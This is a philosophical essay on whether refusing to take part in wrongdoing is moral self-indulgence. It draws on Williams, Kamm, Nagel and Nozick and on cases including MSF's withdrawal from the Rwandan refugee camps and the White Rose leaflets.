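The reason may be fear, particularly of being polluted by contact with the thing, and this can justify an accusation of cowardice. It may also be something like pride. A proud man could bring himself to do the deed, but he does not want it done and will not let others force his hand by arranging reasons for him. Williams thought that pride alone would be too arbitrary when innocent lives are at stake. A third possibility is that the speaker objects to the act on other grounds and is adding that threats and other people's example will not move him. Williams found nothing self-indulgent in that, and for the same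 reason he did not think Glover should have called the thought a principle. Whether those other grounds are good is a separate question, which depends on what makes it wrong to kill one person to save several.

### Dispositions that cannot step aside

The essay ends with an argument against utilitarians who admire Jim's horror of killing but want him to override it. Williams held that a world cannot be full of people with such traits if everyone in it always does what utility requires. Generosity and loyalty are habits of thinking and feeling, and a person who really has them does not treat them as recommendations to set aside whenever utility requires something else.

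He thought people miss this because they imagine that thinking takes up no room in a life, so that someone could reason in any way and still be any kind of person. Utilitarians made the same mistake about whole societies when they imagined an elite who know the true doctrine and keep it from everyone else, without describing any institutions that would make this possible. Glover had defended a secret morality of this kind in his paper, arguing that someone can consistently hold a morality that tells him to practise it in secret, provided the occasions for deception are few enough to be bearable.

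People also suppose that they can detach themselves from a moral feeling once they have judged it mistaken. Glover's example was an atheist, raised as a churchgoer, who feels guilty for lying in bed on Sunday morning. The atheist is surely right to ignore the guilt, although it may feel just like a believer's. Williams, who probably had this passage in mind, answered that a lapsed Catholic who feels guilty about missing Mass wants to be rid of the Church's claims altogether. Jim does not want to lose his horror of killing, and the utilitarian does not want him to lose it either.

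That is a good reply to the example of the atheist, but Glover had a better example. Someone hears about medical experiments on animals and feels revolted. Then he thinks about how much the research matters, finds that his revulsion conflicts with his other feelings, and decides that the revulsion was excessive. He still cares about animals and has kept his integrity. If he can discount a feeling in one case while standing by it in general, perhaps Jim can too.

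Glover also relied on the difference between judging acts and judging people. If Jim simply says he cannot bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a splendid trait that is too strong in him, and would still call the decision wrong. Williams asked what "wrong" adds here. It cannot mean that Jim would have chosen differently if he had deliberated better, because he deliberated as a person with that trait does, and everyone agrees it is good for him to have the trait. So the utilitarian must want the world to contain people who will sometimes reach the wrong answer when they ask themselves what to do.

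A utilitarian can accept that. Drivers brake by reflex when something runs into the road, and we want them to, though braking occasionally causes a crash. In those cases, not braking would still have been better, and saying so afterwards may help someone who has time to think, as Jim does. Williams claimed only that many good dispositions cannot "systematically make way" for utilitarian thought whenever it requires them to. A horror of killing could give way once in a lifetime, in an emergency like Jim's, without contradicting that claim. The argument is a good defence of being someone who finds such acts nearly impossible, but a much weaker defence of a particular refusal.

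### Knowing the motive, and minding about it

An accusation about motives needs evidence of motives, and people's own accounts do not settle much. Taylor discussed Mr Casaubon, the elderly scholar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who sincerely believes that he has devoted his life to learning. Yet he avoids other scholars, refuses to learn German and so never finds out that others have already done work in his field, and marries a woman he expects to admire him. What he avoids finding out is better evidence of his motives than anything he would say about them. Similarly, someone who turned down George's job because of what the weapons do to people would probably want to know who got the post and how the research went. If he preferred not to hear about it, that would be a reason to wonder whether concern for those people was his real motive.

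The captives in the square have a more basic complaint. If Jim refuses, they die, and it is no comfort to them that he was thinking about the wrongness of murder rather than his self-image. Williams did not say that a clean motive excuses a refusal, but the complaint is a fair objection to anyone who thinks it does.

The refuser's motives matter more to the people he will meet next. Queloz (2024), in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics*, explains this with an example from Williams's first book, in which a man gives to charity only to improve his reputation at the Rotary Club. On Queloz's reading, we reserve moral approval for people who give out of principle or sympathy because we want to encourage tendencies that will last. The Rotarian will stop giving when it no longer impresses anyone. Similarly, a person who refuses to take part in cruelty because refusing flatters him may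 go along with it in a place where people laugh at scruples. The relatives of the dead might also care about his motives. Most of us would find it harder to forgive a man who let our brother die because he liked how refusing made him look than one who believed that shooting him would be murder.

The account could also seem too harsh on ordinary people, who often keep themselves going by thinking about their own characters. A nurse at the end of a double shift may tell herself that she is not the kind of person who snaps at patients. A man who has given up drinking may depend on the thought that he is now someone who doesn't drink. Williams left room for this. He allowed that people may need some self-esteem to acquire and keep virtues, and he objected only when thoughts about one's own character take up a disproportionate place. He did not say how much is disproportionate, but the old woman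 with the onion suggests a rough test. The nurse would presumably be glad if a colleague calmed the patient before she got there, whereas someone who felt cheated would be attached to something other than the patient's comfort.

### Three chemists refuse one job

Suppose the laboratory offers George's post in turn to three other chemists, Ruth, Martin and Ines. Each says "I won't have any part in it", and after the third refusal the zealous man gets the job. So far, their words and the effects of their refusals are the same.

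Ruth is afraid of the laboratory. She imagines the work getting into her like a smell that won't wash out. She knows her family needs the money and half wishes she could take the job. If the laboratory offered her a post in a different building, doing calculations whose purpose nobody mentioned, she would probably accept, even though they would be used for the same weapons. She could be accused of cowardice or squeamishness, but not of moral self-indulgence, because she takes no pleasure in her refusal and does not think it does her credit.

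Martin began composing his letter of refusal before he had finished reading the offer. He would also turn down the post in the other building, because he thought a man of principle would not be fooled by it. But he would be disappointed if the laboratory withdrew the offer before he could reply, and he might find the salary harder to resist if he had to keep his refusal secret. Martin has the possessive attitude that Glover described.

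Ines keeps thinking about people choking. The post in the other building does not tempt her, because the gas would be the same. If the director withdrew the offer and cancelled the programme, she would be delighted, and would not mind having missed the chance to say no. The news about the zealous man bothers her in a way it does not bother Martin. She asks how much she could slow the research if she took the post herself, and whether she would be any good at pretending to work. She may decide that she can't do it, or that it would not help enough. A consequentialist may think she decided wrongly, but cannot accuse her of putting her own virtue before the people the gas would kill, since she was thinking about them all along.

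We can infer little about their motives from what they give up. If all three are out of work, they lose the same salary. If Martin has another job offer, he gives up little by refusing, but the same would be true of Ines. The differences might begin to show over the following year. Ines might write to the newspapers about the laboratory or help the next candidate find other work, while Martin would have less reason to, having already sent his letter. Real people are seldom this simple, and someone who refuses such a job may share the motives of Ruth, Martin and Ines without knowing which one led him to refuse.

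## Whom a refusal protects

Ines was thinking about the people the gas would kill, but her refusal saved none of them. A critic could say that her rule is therefore about herself. Someone who cared only about the victims would want as little gas made as possible, whoever made it, and would have no use for a rule that only stopped her from making it herself. If that is right, any refusal that lets a greater harm happen serves the refuser, whatever her motive. Philosophers have tested the idea mostly on cases of killing, where it is easier to see who gains and who loses.

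### Killing one to prevent five killings

A constraint is a moral bar on a kind of act, even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. Most people accept at least one. They think, for instance, that a woman may not murder a stranger even if a gang will murder five other people unless she does. Unlike the man Jim would shoot, the stranger will be safe if she refuses.

A constraint against murder looks paradoxical when it forbids one murder that would prevent five. Presumably we forbid murder because it is terrible, and five murders are more terrible than one. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how it can be wrong to do what leaves the fewest such wrongs in the world. The puzzle also arises for non-utilitarians, since someone may think murder wrong in itself, apart from any suffering it causes, and still want as little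 of it as possible.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner leaned towards this last view. He imagined kidnappers who will torture a hundred innocent people to death unless he tortures one. He was inclined to think that he should torture the one, though he would still have done a wrong that he had to justify. Agent-relativists think that each of us should give extra weight to avoiding our own wrongs. Gardner sympathised with their opponents, the agent-neutralists, who regard it as squeamish or self-indulgent to care more about one's own wrongs than about other people's. This is a theoretical version of the clean-hands charge, and it rests on the assumption that anyone who defends a constraint must be ranking wrongs by who commits them.

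Thomas Nagel had already answered part of the charge in *War and Massacre* (1972), written during the Vietnam War. He defended absolute limits on what soldiers may do to people, and he expected critics to say that such limits put a soldier's moral purity ahead of the lives he could save by ignoring them. Nagel replied that murder can make someone impure only if there is already something wrong with murder, so the wish to stay pure cannot be the basic reason for not murdering. He also argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity for a good enough end is incoherent, because if the end justifies the act, the person has done what he ought to do and keeps his integrity.

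The point about purity is hard to fault, but Nagel's argument about integrity achieves less than it seems to. It refutes anyone who tells Jim that shooting would be wrong but that he should nobly do it anyway. A utilitarian, however, tells Jim that shooting is right. The argument then shows only that Jim keeps his integrity by doing whatever is right, which doesn't settle whether he should shoot. Walzer would reject the argument altogether, since he thought that a politician can do the right thing and still be guilty. Nagel himself ended the essay by allowing that the world may sometimes leave a person no course free of guilt, which is in tension with the idea that a justified act leaves integrity untouched.

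Nagel thought that whatever we do to a person should be something we could justify to him, and not only to the world at large. If you leave a man on a sinking ship because you can save several others instead, you can give him that reason to his face, even if he begs you to stay. A torturer has no such reason to give the person he is torturing. Nagel was asking what a soldier owes to the person in front of him, not what the act will do to the soldier.

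### The claim of the person killed

The American philosopher Frances Kamm, who has written about these cases since the 1980s, developed the view that constraints are grounded in the victim. She holds that the woman may not murder the stranger because he has a claim against being killed for other people's benefit. That claim holds against anyone who would kill him, however they feel about themselves.

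One objection is that the five have the same claim, and that respecting it once means watching the gang violate it five times. Kamm replied that if the woman were permitted to kill, each of the six would be a person whom others may kill when doing so saves enough people. If she may not, all six have a higher moral standing, and the five keep it even while the gang is killing them, because the gang is not allowed to murder them. For Kamm, a person's standing depends on what others may do to him, not on how often others break the rule.

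Shelly Kagan, who defends consequentialism, answered that we might care just as much about being people whom others must save. A morality with constraints makes it harder to justify using us but easier to justify not saving us, and it is not obvious whether protection from being used or a claim to be saved gives us the higher standing. The families of the five might take little comfort in knowing that the gang had no right to do it. Kamm's account may not resolve the paradox, but it explains how a person can take a constraint seriously without thinking about himself.

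### The man who planted the bomb

One case counts strongly against the idea that constraints are about clean hands. Suppose a man planted a bomb yesterday that is about to kill five people. He is now horrified, but he is across a river and cannot reach the bomb or warn anyone. He has a rifle, and if he shoots a passer-by standing next to the bomb, her body will fall on it and smother the blast.

Suppose a man has set in motion the murder of five people and can now save them by shooting a passer-by. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people, and if he shoots, he will have murdered one. A man who wanted to commit as few murders as possible would shoot. Yet people who accept the constraint against killing think he may not kill the passer-by to stop his own crime, just as he may not kill her to prevent someone else's. Kamm used a case of this type to argue that the constraint does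 not come from the agent's concern with his own record. A person who shot her to improve his total would be a better example of moral self-indulgence than anyone who refuses.

The example has to put the five killings beyond the man's control, because if they were still choices for him to make, he could simply not make them. A defender of the clean-hands reading can also say that the rule concerns only what a person does now, and that yesterday's bomb is in the past. But people who worry about their moral record worry about yesterday too, so a rule that protected the man's purity only in the present would need some further explanation. The passer-by explains the rule's focus on the present, because she is alive and he is about to shoot her.

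The case will not persuade a utilitarian, who thinks the man should shoot because it would save four lives, and would say the same if a stranger had planted the bomb. It shows only that people who accept the constraint do not do so to minimize their own crimes. A particular person might still refuse for that reason. Martin could obey the rule because he likes himself better for obeying it, even though the rule exists for the sake of strangers.

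### Purity and integrity

Whatever the purpose of moral constraints, a person may also simply want to stay pure. In *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* (1983), Thomas Hill, who works in the Kantian tradition, asked whether that wish deserves its bad name. He considered people who will not do a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one, and he thought that they need not be self-righteous. Whether the wish benefits other people depends on what the purity consists of. Someone who wants never to have cheated anybody has to treat people honestly, which benefits them, while someone who wants never to have been near anything disreputable can stay at home and help nobody.

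Cheshire Calhoun made a different criticism of the clean-hands picture of integrity in *Standing for Something* (1995). On that picture, a person of integrity refuses to do certain things, whatever the consequences. Calhoun thought this account, like those of integrity as wholeness or as loyalty to one's deepest commitments, describes only a person's relation to himself. She argued that integrity is also a social virtue. Someone who has it stands by his own best judgement in front of other people who are trying to work out what is worth doing, and does so because he thinks his judgement ought to matter to them.

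On Calhoun's account, George would show little integrity if he turned down the post with an excuse about his health, and more if he told the older chemist what he thought of the work and listened to the answer. He could also show integrity by taking the job, if he had concluded that he should and was ready to say why.

### When the wrong is someone else's

Kamm's argument is hard to apply to George's case. The stranger has a claim against the woman who would kill him, but George would be only an accomplice. To say that his refusal respects someone's claim, we need to know what an accomplice does to the victim.

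Gardner thought that an accomplice must make a difference. He was puzzled by Solzhenitsyn's "not through me", because it suggests that a wrong can come into the world through someone who has no effect on it. On his account, the main wrongdoer and the accomplice both affect the world, the accomplice by affecting what the main wrongdoer does. A person who pays a hitman causes a death, but the hitman is the killer. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked up without food has killed her, while a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning her is at most complicit in the killing. Someone who tries to help a burglar but has no effect on him has tried and failed to be an accomplice.

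A harder case is the burglar who uses tools you lent him but could have got in without them. Gardner answers that you have added a burglary you helped with and removed one you would have had no part in, and that you may offset the first against the second only if you lent the tools in order to prevent the second. For the same reason, an arms dealer cannot defend himself by saying that a rival would have made the sale, unless he sold in order to keep the rival out. George could thus use the older chemist's argument if he took the post to keep the zealous man out of it, but not if he took it for the salary and thought of the zealous man afterwards.

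This is persuasive about excuses, but by the end "difference" means very little. The householder whose door the burglar would have forced anyway is no better off if you keep your tools at home. Christopher Kutz, an American philosopher, drops the requirement that an accomplice make a difference. According to Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Kutz holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, however little his own part mattered. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them into land mines. Kutz's principle covers many people who would like to escape blame because they were part of a crowd. But the less an accomplice's part matters to anybody, the harder it is to say whom he would protect by refusing, which revives the charge that he is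 only keeping his own hands clean.

Lepora and Goodin avoid an all-or-nothing answer by grading complicity. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, an article on fertility medicine that borrows their scheme, sets out the factors:

- how responsible the contributors were, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and whether they knew that they were contributing and that the main act was wrong
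- how much they contributed, which depends on such things as how central and how close to the wrong their part was, whether anyone could undo it, and whether they helped with the planning
- how far they shared the wrongdoers' purpose, and how much that purpose guided what they did

Lepora and Goodin also consider how bad the main wrong was, and they judge a contribution to it largely by its consequences. Other things being equal, a scientist who sells a bomb component to a government that tests the bomb in mid-ocean does less wrong than one whose buyer drops the bomb on a city.

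### The refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists and the militias they directed killed between 800,000 and a million Rwandan Tutsi, along with many Hutu who opposed them. A rebel army led by Tutsi exiles then took the country. The defeated soldiers and officials fled to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), Tanzania and Burundi and took hundreds of thousands of people with them, some by threats. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was among the agencies that went to help, but its national sections came to opposite conclusions about whether to stay. Binet's *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (2026) reconstructs the quarrel from minutes, faxes and later interviews. The book is MSF's own history, but it gives plenty of room to people who thought their colleagues were badly wrong.

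Once the agencies had brought a cholera epidemic in Zaire under control, their staff saw that the leaders of the genocide were running the camps. These leaders drew up inflated lists for food distribution. In Katale camp, food was handed out for 220,000 people, although one aid coordinator put the real number at 140,000 at most. A tenth of the refugees were still malnourished. The leaders trained fighters to retake Rwanda, and their militias killed refugees who wanted to go home, sometimes in front of aid workers. In the Tanzanian camps, where agencies supervised the distribution family by family, MSF's French coordinator reported no large-scale theft, but the leaders taxed the refugees' food and the wages of local staff.

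Lepora and Goodin think the main wrong was that the people who had carried out the genocide used refugees as human shields. The charities did not plan or want this, and did not share its purpose. But they knowingly contributed to it by providing supplies and by treating the leaders as people to do business with. Lepora and Goodin therefore think the charities did something more serious than looking the other way. Some contributions mattered more than others. The decision to set up the camps without separating armed men from civilians made the abuse possible. The UN refugee agency later hired 300 people to keep order and let the camp leaders choose them. A charity that brought food and water during the cholera epidemic was essential to the abuse only if the leaders diverted its supplies and could not have managed without them.

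They conclude that helping at the height of the epidemic was right, but that an agency should refuse once the harm it contributes to outweighs the good it does. They do not think the agencies should have stayed out to protect their own moral integrity.

The board of MSF's French section voted on 28 October 1994 to leave all the camps within a month. In early November fifteen agencies, including the French, Belgian and Dutch sections of MSF, threatened to withdraw unless somebody disarmed the camps and separated the leaders from the refugees. The French section stopped work around Bukavu, in Zaire, in mid-November and left Tanzania in December. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed. The Belgians called their policy "humanitarian resistance" and cut staff and salaries to reduce what the leaders could take. The Dutch gathered evidence and lobbied governments. In July 1995, as Binet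 records, the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to end their programmes because nothing had improved, and they had left by the end of the year.

### What the departure did

The departure had little visible effect on the camps. On 30 November 1994 the UN Security Council indefinitely postponed a plan to send troops there. In December a member of MSF's French board asked whether the withdrawal had pushed the other agencies into a tougher position. According to the minutes, the answer was that it had had no effect, or perhaps a marginal one, and that the shared diagnosis had got things moving. The directors of the Belgian and Dutch sections, who were present, had their own reasons to say so. An MSF press officer recalled that after the agencies' joint threat the leaders became more discreet, setting up civilian groups to deal with the charities and moving their bases just outside the camps,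 but kept control. The camps lasted until October 1996.

The patients probably lost less than the critics feared. In Lumasi, the Tanzanian camp where the French section worked, the British charity Christian Outreach took over its programmes. The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps* quoted Fiona Terry, the section's coordinator in Tanzania, as saying that 2 to 4 per cent of the refugees were malnourished, compared with about 7 per cent of the Tanzanians living nearby. These figures are relevant to whether the section could safely leave, but they don't cover the camps in Zaire, where conditions were worse.

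If another charity does the same work in the same hospital, the leaders are hardly weaker, and the French section's departure seems to have changed little except which charity did the work. Its defenders would say that they had hoped for more. Jean-Hervé Bradol, who managed the programme from Paris, thought that all the sections should have left together, and the president of the French board thought that a joint departure would have had a much greater impact. Nobody can know whether it would have, because the sections did not leave together. Terry had warned Paris that the French section would achieve little in Tanzania by leaving on its own. She agreed with the moral argument but could not honestly tell other agencies that leaving would do the refugees more good than staying.

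### Was it moral narcissism?

Colleagues made much the same accusation against the French section that the critics in Glover's work make against scrupulous people. The Belgian coordinator in Goma called withdrawal an abdication of responsibility and a launch of missiles aimed at the media. Wouter Kok, who ran the Dutch programme in Tanzania, thought a medical charity had no business using food to punish the guilty, because that made it both judge and jailer.

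Dominique Martin, a French programme manager, had an answer to Terry. He wrote that the moral question was not "a problem of good conscience". MSF's presence, he argued, was making the leaders look legitimate, and MSF must not strengthen killers who were preparing to kill again. On this account, the refusal was for the sake of people in Rwanda whom the leaders hoped to murder and the refugees they were holding hostage. A leaflet for donors said that an organisation must at least not take part in the evil, which is close to "not through me", but it immediately added that the organisation must not stop there.

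The evidence about motive is mixed. The French section told its staff that it would reconsider if conditions in the camps changed substantially, and Terry arranged for another charity to take over the hospital because her team would not simply walk out. Someone concerned only with looking clean would have had less reason to do either. But the president of the board described the departure as meant "as much to safeguard our principles of action as to provoke a reaction". That could mean keeping faith with the people the principles concern or keeping one's own record clean, and he may not have separated the two. Staying had temptations as well. Françoise Bouchet-Saulnier, the French section's legal adviser, complained that the Dutch had first collected evidence to explain why MSF might have to leave, then said they had to stay to collect evidence.

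Walker and London's *Weight(s) of Complicity* (2018) replied to an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that called this suspicion "moral narcissism". The article, written partly by people working for MSF, used the term for moral self-indulgence among aid workers implicated in wrongdoing. It examined later MSF work in Myanmar, in Libyan detention centres and on the border between Syria and Jordan, rather than the Rwandan camps. It argued that the idea of complicity can alert an agency to a harm it is contributing to, but cannot settle whether it should leave. To decide that, the agency has to weigh the good and harm it is likely to do, and ask the people affected what they want. Where leaving means certain suffering now in exchange for a political gain that may never come, the article argued that the suffering should count for more.

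Walker and London replied that neglecting complicity can lead to a moral narcissism of its own. An agency sure of its good intentions may, for example, come to think that nothing it is involved in can be very bad. They say such work puts at risk the people whom the agency's contribution may harm, the moral integrity of the agency and its staff, and the public's trust in the agency. They doubt that there is one best way to balance these concerns, and suggest that agencies that weigh them differently might together serve people better than a single rule for all.

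MSF's split looks a little like that, since some sections kept treating patients while another protested publicly. But the people involved did not see it as a sensible division of labour. When the Dutch section offered to take over the French programmes in Lumasi, Terry was furious, because one part of MSF would have been filling the gap another had left in protest. A mixture of policies helps only if the groups that stay do not cancel the effect of the others' withdrawal. The article recommends asking the refugees which they preferred, but that would have been hard, because people in these camps who said they wanted to go home risked being murdered for it.

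## Refusing when it changes nothing

The French section of MSF left the refugee camps, but this hardly weakened the men who ran them. In many refusals, the wrong likewise goes ahead much as it would have anyway, and the person who refused loses a salary or, under some governments, his life. If he knew in advance that he would neither stop nor slow the wrong, it is hard to say what his refusal was for.

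### Taking sides

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, first published in 1979, Hill (1991) describes two common attitudes to a protest that will achieve nothing. Some people admire anyone who denounces a serious injustice at risk to himself, whether or not it does any good. Others think him foolish and suspect he only wants to be, or look, morally pure.

Hill defended the protester on the grounds that he may want to dissociate himself from the wrongdoers and side with their victims. This makes most sense when the protester already has some connection with the wrongdoers. Suppose a man belongs to a club whose committee turns away Jewish applicants. The committee acts in the members' name, so the policy is partly his even if he opposes it. If he resigns in protest, the committee may carry on as before, but it no longer acts for him, and he has sided with the people it rejected.

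*Desert and Dissociation* argues that a person can become complicit in a wrong by failing to dissociate himself from it. If so, "not through me" makes more sense than Gardner thought, because a member can be implicated in what his club does without making any difference to it. But most of us belong to countries, churches and companies that do some wrong, and nobody can resign from everything. The idea therefore needs some limit, such as how serious the wrong is or how far the wrongdoers speak for us.

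The American philosopher Robert Adams (1997) approached the question in *Symbolic Value* through martyrs, people who suffer for testifying to something that others oppose. He tells a story about Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who had publicly opposed the Nazis in the 1930s. On 17 June 1940 Bonhoeffer was sitting outside a seaside café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. People jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to Bethge to do the same. He later told Bethge that they would have to run risks for very different things, "but not for that salute". Adams did not presume to say that Bonhoeffer should have acted otherwise, but he would have liked Bonhoeffer's life story better without the salute. He thought nearly everyone would admire a refusal, though it would probably have achieved nothing.

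The explanation lies in what the person is testifying for or against, not in truthfulness. As Adams pointed out, we would think much less of someone who refused to escape from the Nazis on forged papers on the grounds that forgery is a kind of lie. Adams held that a large part of being good is being for good things and against bad ones, and that this takes symbols, so a dog can like gentle treatment but cannot be in favour of gentleness. He added that someone who hides every sign of his opposition to Nazism for long enough may begin to wonder whether he is really opposed to it or only wishes he were.

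That argument shows that people need some way of expressing what they stand for, but a conversation at home might be enough, so it does not yet show that anyone should risk prison. But the salute was itself a declaration of loyalty, so anyone who gave it was declaring support for the wrong side. George's job is different, because taking a laboratory post is not a declaration of anything in particular. He could take it while telling everyone he met that he hated the weapons. His refusal can still express something, but he would have to explain what it meant.

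Adams also thought that most modern moral theories offer nothing to people who are helpless, because they treat ethics only as a guide to changing things. Yet everyone is helpless at times. When a friend is seriously ill, we send flowers because we want to be on his side, even though they won't cure him.

### Protest and self-respect

In *Self-Respect and Protest* (1976), Bernard Boxill considered the victims of injustice themselves. He began with a dispute among Black Americans at the turn of the twentieth century. Booker T. Washington doubted that protest would do them much good, while W. E. B. Du Bois feared that people who silently put up with their treatment would lose their self-respect.

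Boxill defended protest as a way for a powerless person to get evidence of his own self-respect. Such a person may pretend to be servile to stay safe, and may keep his self-respect while pretending. But he will want to know that he still has it, and the better he pretends, the less evidence he has. Protesting makes his belief in his own worth unmistakable, at least to himself, whether or not it convinces his oppressors. A passage in *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (Crooked Timber, 2020) applies similar reasoning to people who fight back when they see no prospect of justice.

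Part of the value Boxill described is an effect that a utilitarian can count, since the protester ends up surer of himself. The objection that he is thinking about his own character, which was Williams's mark of moral self-indulgence, is weak here. Part of the injustice is that other people deny his worth, and he responds by asserting it. A well-paid chemist who refuses a job out of self-respect cannot defend himself this way, since nobody was denying that he was their equal.

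### The White Rose

Between 27 June and 12 July 1942 two Munich students, Hans Scholl and Alexander Schmorell, wrote four anti-Nazi leaflets headed "Leaflets of the White Rose". They wrote mainly for educated Germans, according to the White Rose Foundation's *Leaflets of the White Rose*, and quoted classical literature to persuade readers that they had a duty to resist. The group posted the leaflets to addresses all over Munich. Recipients handed at least a couple of hundred to the Gestapo, according to Spartacus Educational's *White Rose Anti-Nazi Resistance Group*. Later the friends took suitcases of leaflets to other cities by train. The Zinn Education Project's *White Rose Leaflets* (2014) describes how they would put the case on a luggage rack and sit somewhere else.

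On 18 February 1943 a caretaker caught Hans Scholl and his sister Sophie distributing the sixth leaflet at the university. Hans was carrying a draft of a seventh, handwritten by Christoph Probst, a father of three. Four days later the regime executed the Scholls and Probst. By the end of the year it had also executed Schmorell, the student Willi Graf, and Kurt Huber, the professor who wrote most of the sixth leaflet.

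No uprising followed, and it took Allied armies to remove Hitler. Most people admire the group anyway, and a theory on which only results matter has to explain why. Their courage alone does not seem to explain it, since plenty of SS men were brave and we do not feel the same way about them. We also care what the students were brave for, as Adams's account would predict.

The case is still an awkward test of symbolic value, because the students were trying to get results. The first leaflet, in the White Rose Foundation's translation, warns of what will happen "if everyone waits for his neighbour to take the first step", and asks readers to copy it and pass it on. The group distributed thousands of copies of the fifth, which was titled "Leaflets of the Resistance Movement in Germany" to suggest that a large organised opposition already existed. Under a dictatorship people cannot easily find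 out how many others share their opinions, and someone who learns that others agree may act. The students could have been reasonable even if they misjudged their chances.

The members of the White Rose did not all take quite the same side, either. The second leaflet told readers that Germans had murdered three hundred thousand Jews in Poland. The sixth, written by Huber, called eloquently for freedom, but the Center for White Rose Studies' *The Leaflets* concludes that he meant freedom for Aryans.

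The Warsaw ghetto is a purer example. By 1943 the Jews who remained there knew that the Germans meant to kill them all and that fighting would almost certainly not save them. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, defends their choice to fight on the ground that a wrong of that size demanded a response even if nobody could prevent it. On this view, protest is a way of registering dissent, and it should target those responsible and be strong enough to answer the wrong without being excessive. A petition would not have been strong enough in the ghetto. The requirement of strength is hard to apply outside such cases. If a protest must match the wrong, six leaflets were a feeble response to the murder of millions, yet few people would have asked the students to do more.

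### Nozick's formula

The ghetto fighters had little to lose by fighting. The students in Munich could have finished their degrees, so a defence of what they did has to say how much a symbolic act is worth when it costs something. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, proposed a way of adding it up. The decision-value of an act A is

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

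CEU is causally expected utility, or how good the act's effects are likely to be. EEU is evidentially expected utility, or how good things are likely to be given that the person does the act, even where the act is only a sign of them. Nozick's example was the Calvinists, who thought that a person's conduct could show that God had chosen to save him but could not bring it about. SU is symbolic utility, the value an act has because of what it stands for. The three W's are weights, and the person should choose the act with the highest weighted total.

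Suppose George knows that the laboratory's work will go on at the same pace whoever takes the post. If he accepts, his family gets a salary, which we can score as a causal utility of 1, but to him the job stands for siding with people who make poison gas, and he gives that a symbolic utility of −4. If he refuses, the causal utility is 0 and the symbolic utility is 1. The evidential utilities are equal, so they cancel out. With the causal weight set at 1, taking the job scores 1 − 4Ws and refusing scores Ws. Refusing wins if

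Ws > 1 − 4Ws, that is, if Ws > 0.2.

With a symbolic weight of 0.1, taking the job scores 0.6 and refusing scores 0.1. With a weight of 0.5, taking the job scores −1 and refusing scores 0.5. For refusing to score higher, the weight has to exceed the causal loss divided by the symbolic gain, which here is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. If George needed the salary to pay for an operation for one of his children, and we scored that at 20, the weight would have to exceed 4. In the ghetto, where people expected to die either way, the causal loss was close to zero, so almost any weight would have been enough.

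Accepting and refusing need not have equal evidential utility. If George thought that chemists like him tend to decide alike, his refusal would be evidence that others were refusing too, so refusing would have the higher utility. But he has no reason to think that he and the zealous man tend to decide alike.

Nozick had no theory of how large the weights should be, though he said he would welcome one, and he allowed that they might differ from one kind of decision to another. The figure of 0.2 is less informative than it seems, because if George had scored the symbolic utilities at −40 and 10, the threshold would have been 0.02 and his choice would have been the same. The formula can show only how much good George would give up to avoid standing for poison gas.

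He can find that out by imagining higher stakes. Perhaps he would refuse the job for the salary but take it if it paid for the operation. He can then ask whether he would accept another chemist with hungry children making the same trade. This would show whether he is being consistent, though a fanatic can be consistent too.

Nozick offered two other checks. He assumed that an act cannot have more symbolic value than the thing it stands for, so refusing to attend a dull official dinner cannot matter as much as refusing to help run a camp. He also observed that we would no longer want to act on many symbolic meanings if we knew where they came from. If George discovered that he was mostly trying to outdo his pacifist father, he might care less about the job's symbolism. Neither check will persuade a utilitarian, who gives symbolic value no weight. Nozick asked why bringing something about should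 be so much better than symbolising it that symbols do not count at all. A utilitarian can answer that what happens affects the victims, whatever it symbolises.

### Being seen to refuse

Refusals also have ordinary effects on people who hear about them. A refusal can make it easier for the next person to refuse, and if enough people follow, a norm may develop that decent chemists do not do such work. It can also serve as a warning, which people are more likely to believe if the person refusing has given something up.

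Suppose an engineer says the storage tanks at his plant are dangerous, and a local journalist thinks there is a one in three chance that he believes it. Half of the engineers who believed it would write to the newspaper, but so would 40 per cent of those who merely had a grudge against the company. A letter therefore raises the journalist's estimate only to about 38 per cent. Half of the believers would also give up a well-paid job over it, but only 5 per cent of the others would. If he resigns, the estimate rises to 83 per cent. It would rise much less if he had a better job waiting, and not at all if he said he was leaving for family reasons. The resignation is evidence only that he is sincere, and a sincere engineer can be wrong about the tanks. The same goes for someone who resigns from an AI company to warn the public about what it is building.

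A refusal's effect on a norm and the warning it gives others both belong under causal utility. Someone who also counts the warning as part of what his refusal stands for counts it twice, which makes refusing look better than it is. To separate the causal reasons from the symbolic ones, he can imagine that nobody will ever hear of his refusal. It would then have no effect on the norm and warn no one, so any remaining reason to refuse would be symbolic.

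Public protests are therefore poor evidence that symbolic value exists. LSE's *What's the Point of Protest?* (2023) replies to the philosopher Jonathan Parry, agreeing that a protest can be worthwhile without changing policy but disagreeing about why. About 1.5 million people marched in London in 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the war anyway. But a march of that size may have made later governments more cautious, and someone who admires it may have that effect in mind.

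According to Nozick, one sign that people support a policy for what it symbolizes is that they keep supporting it despite strong evidence that it does not work, and sometimes will not look at the evidence. He suggested some anti-drug measures as an example. Similarly, a man who keeps calling his refusal a warning long after it is clear that nobody is listening probably has some other reason for refusing.

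### Self-indulgence under another name

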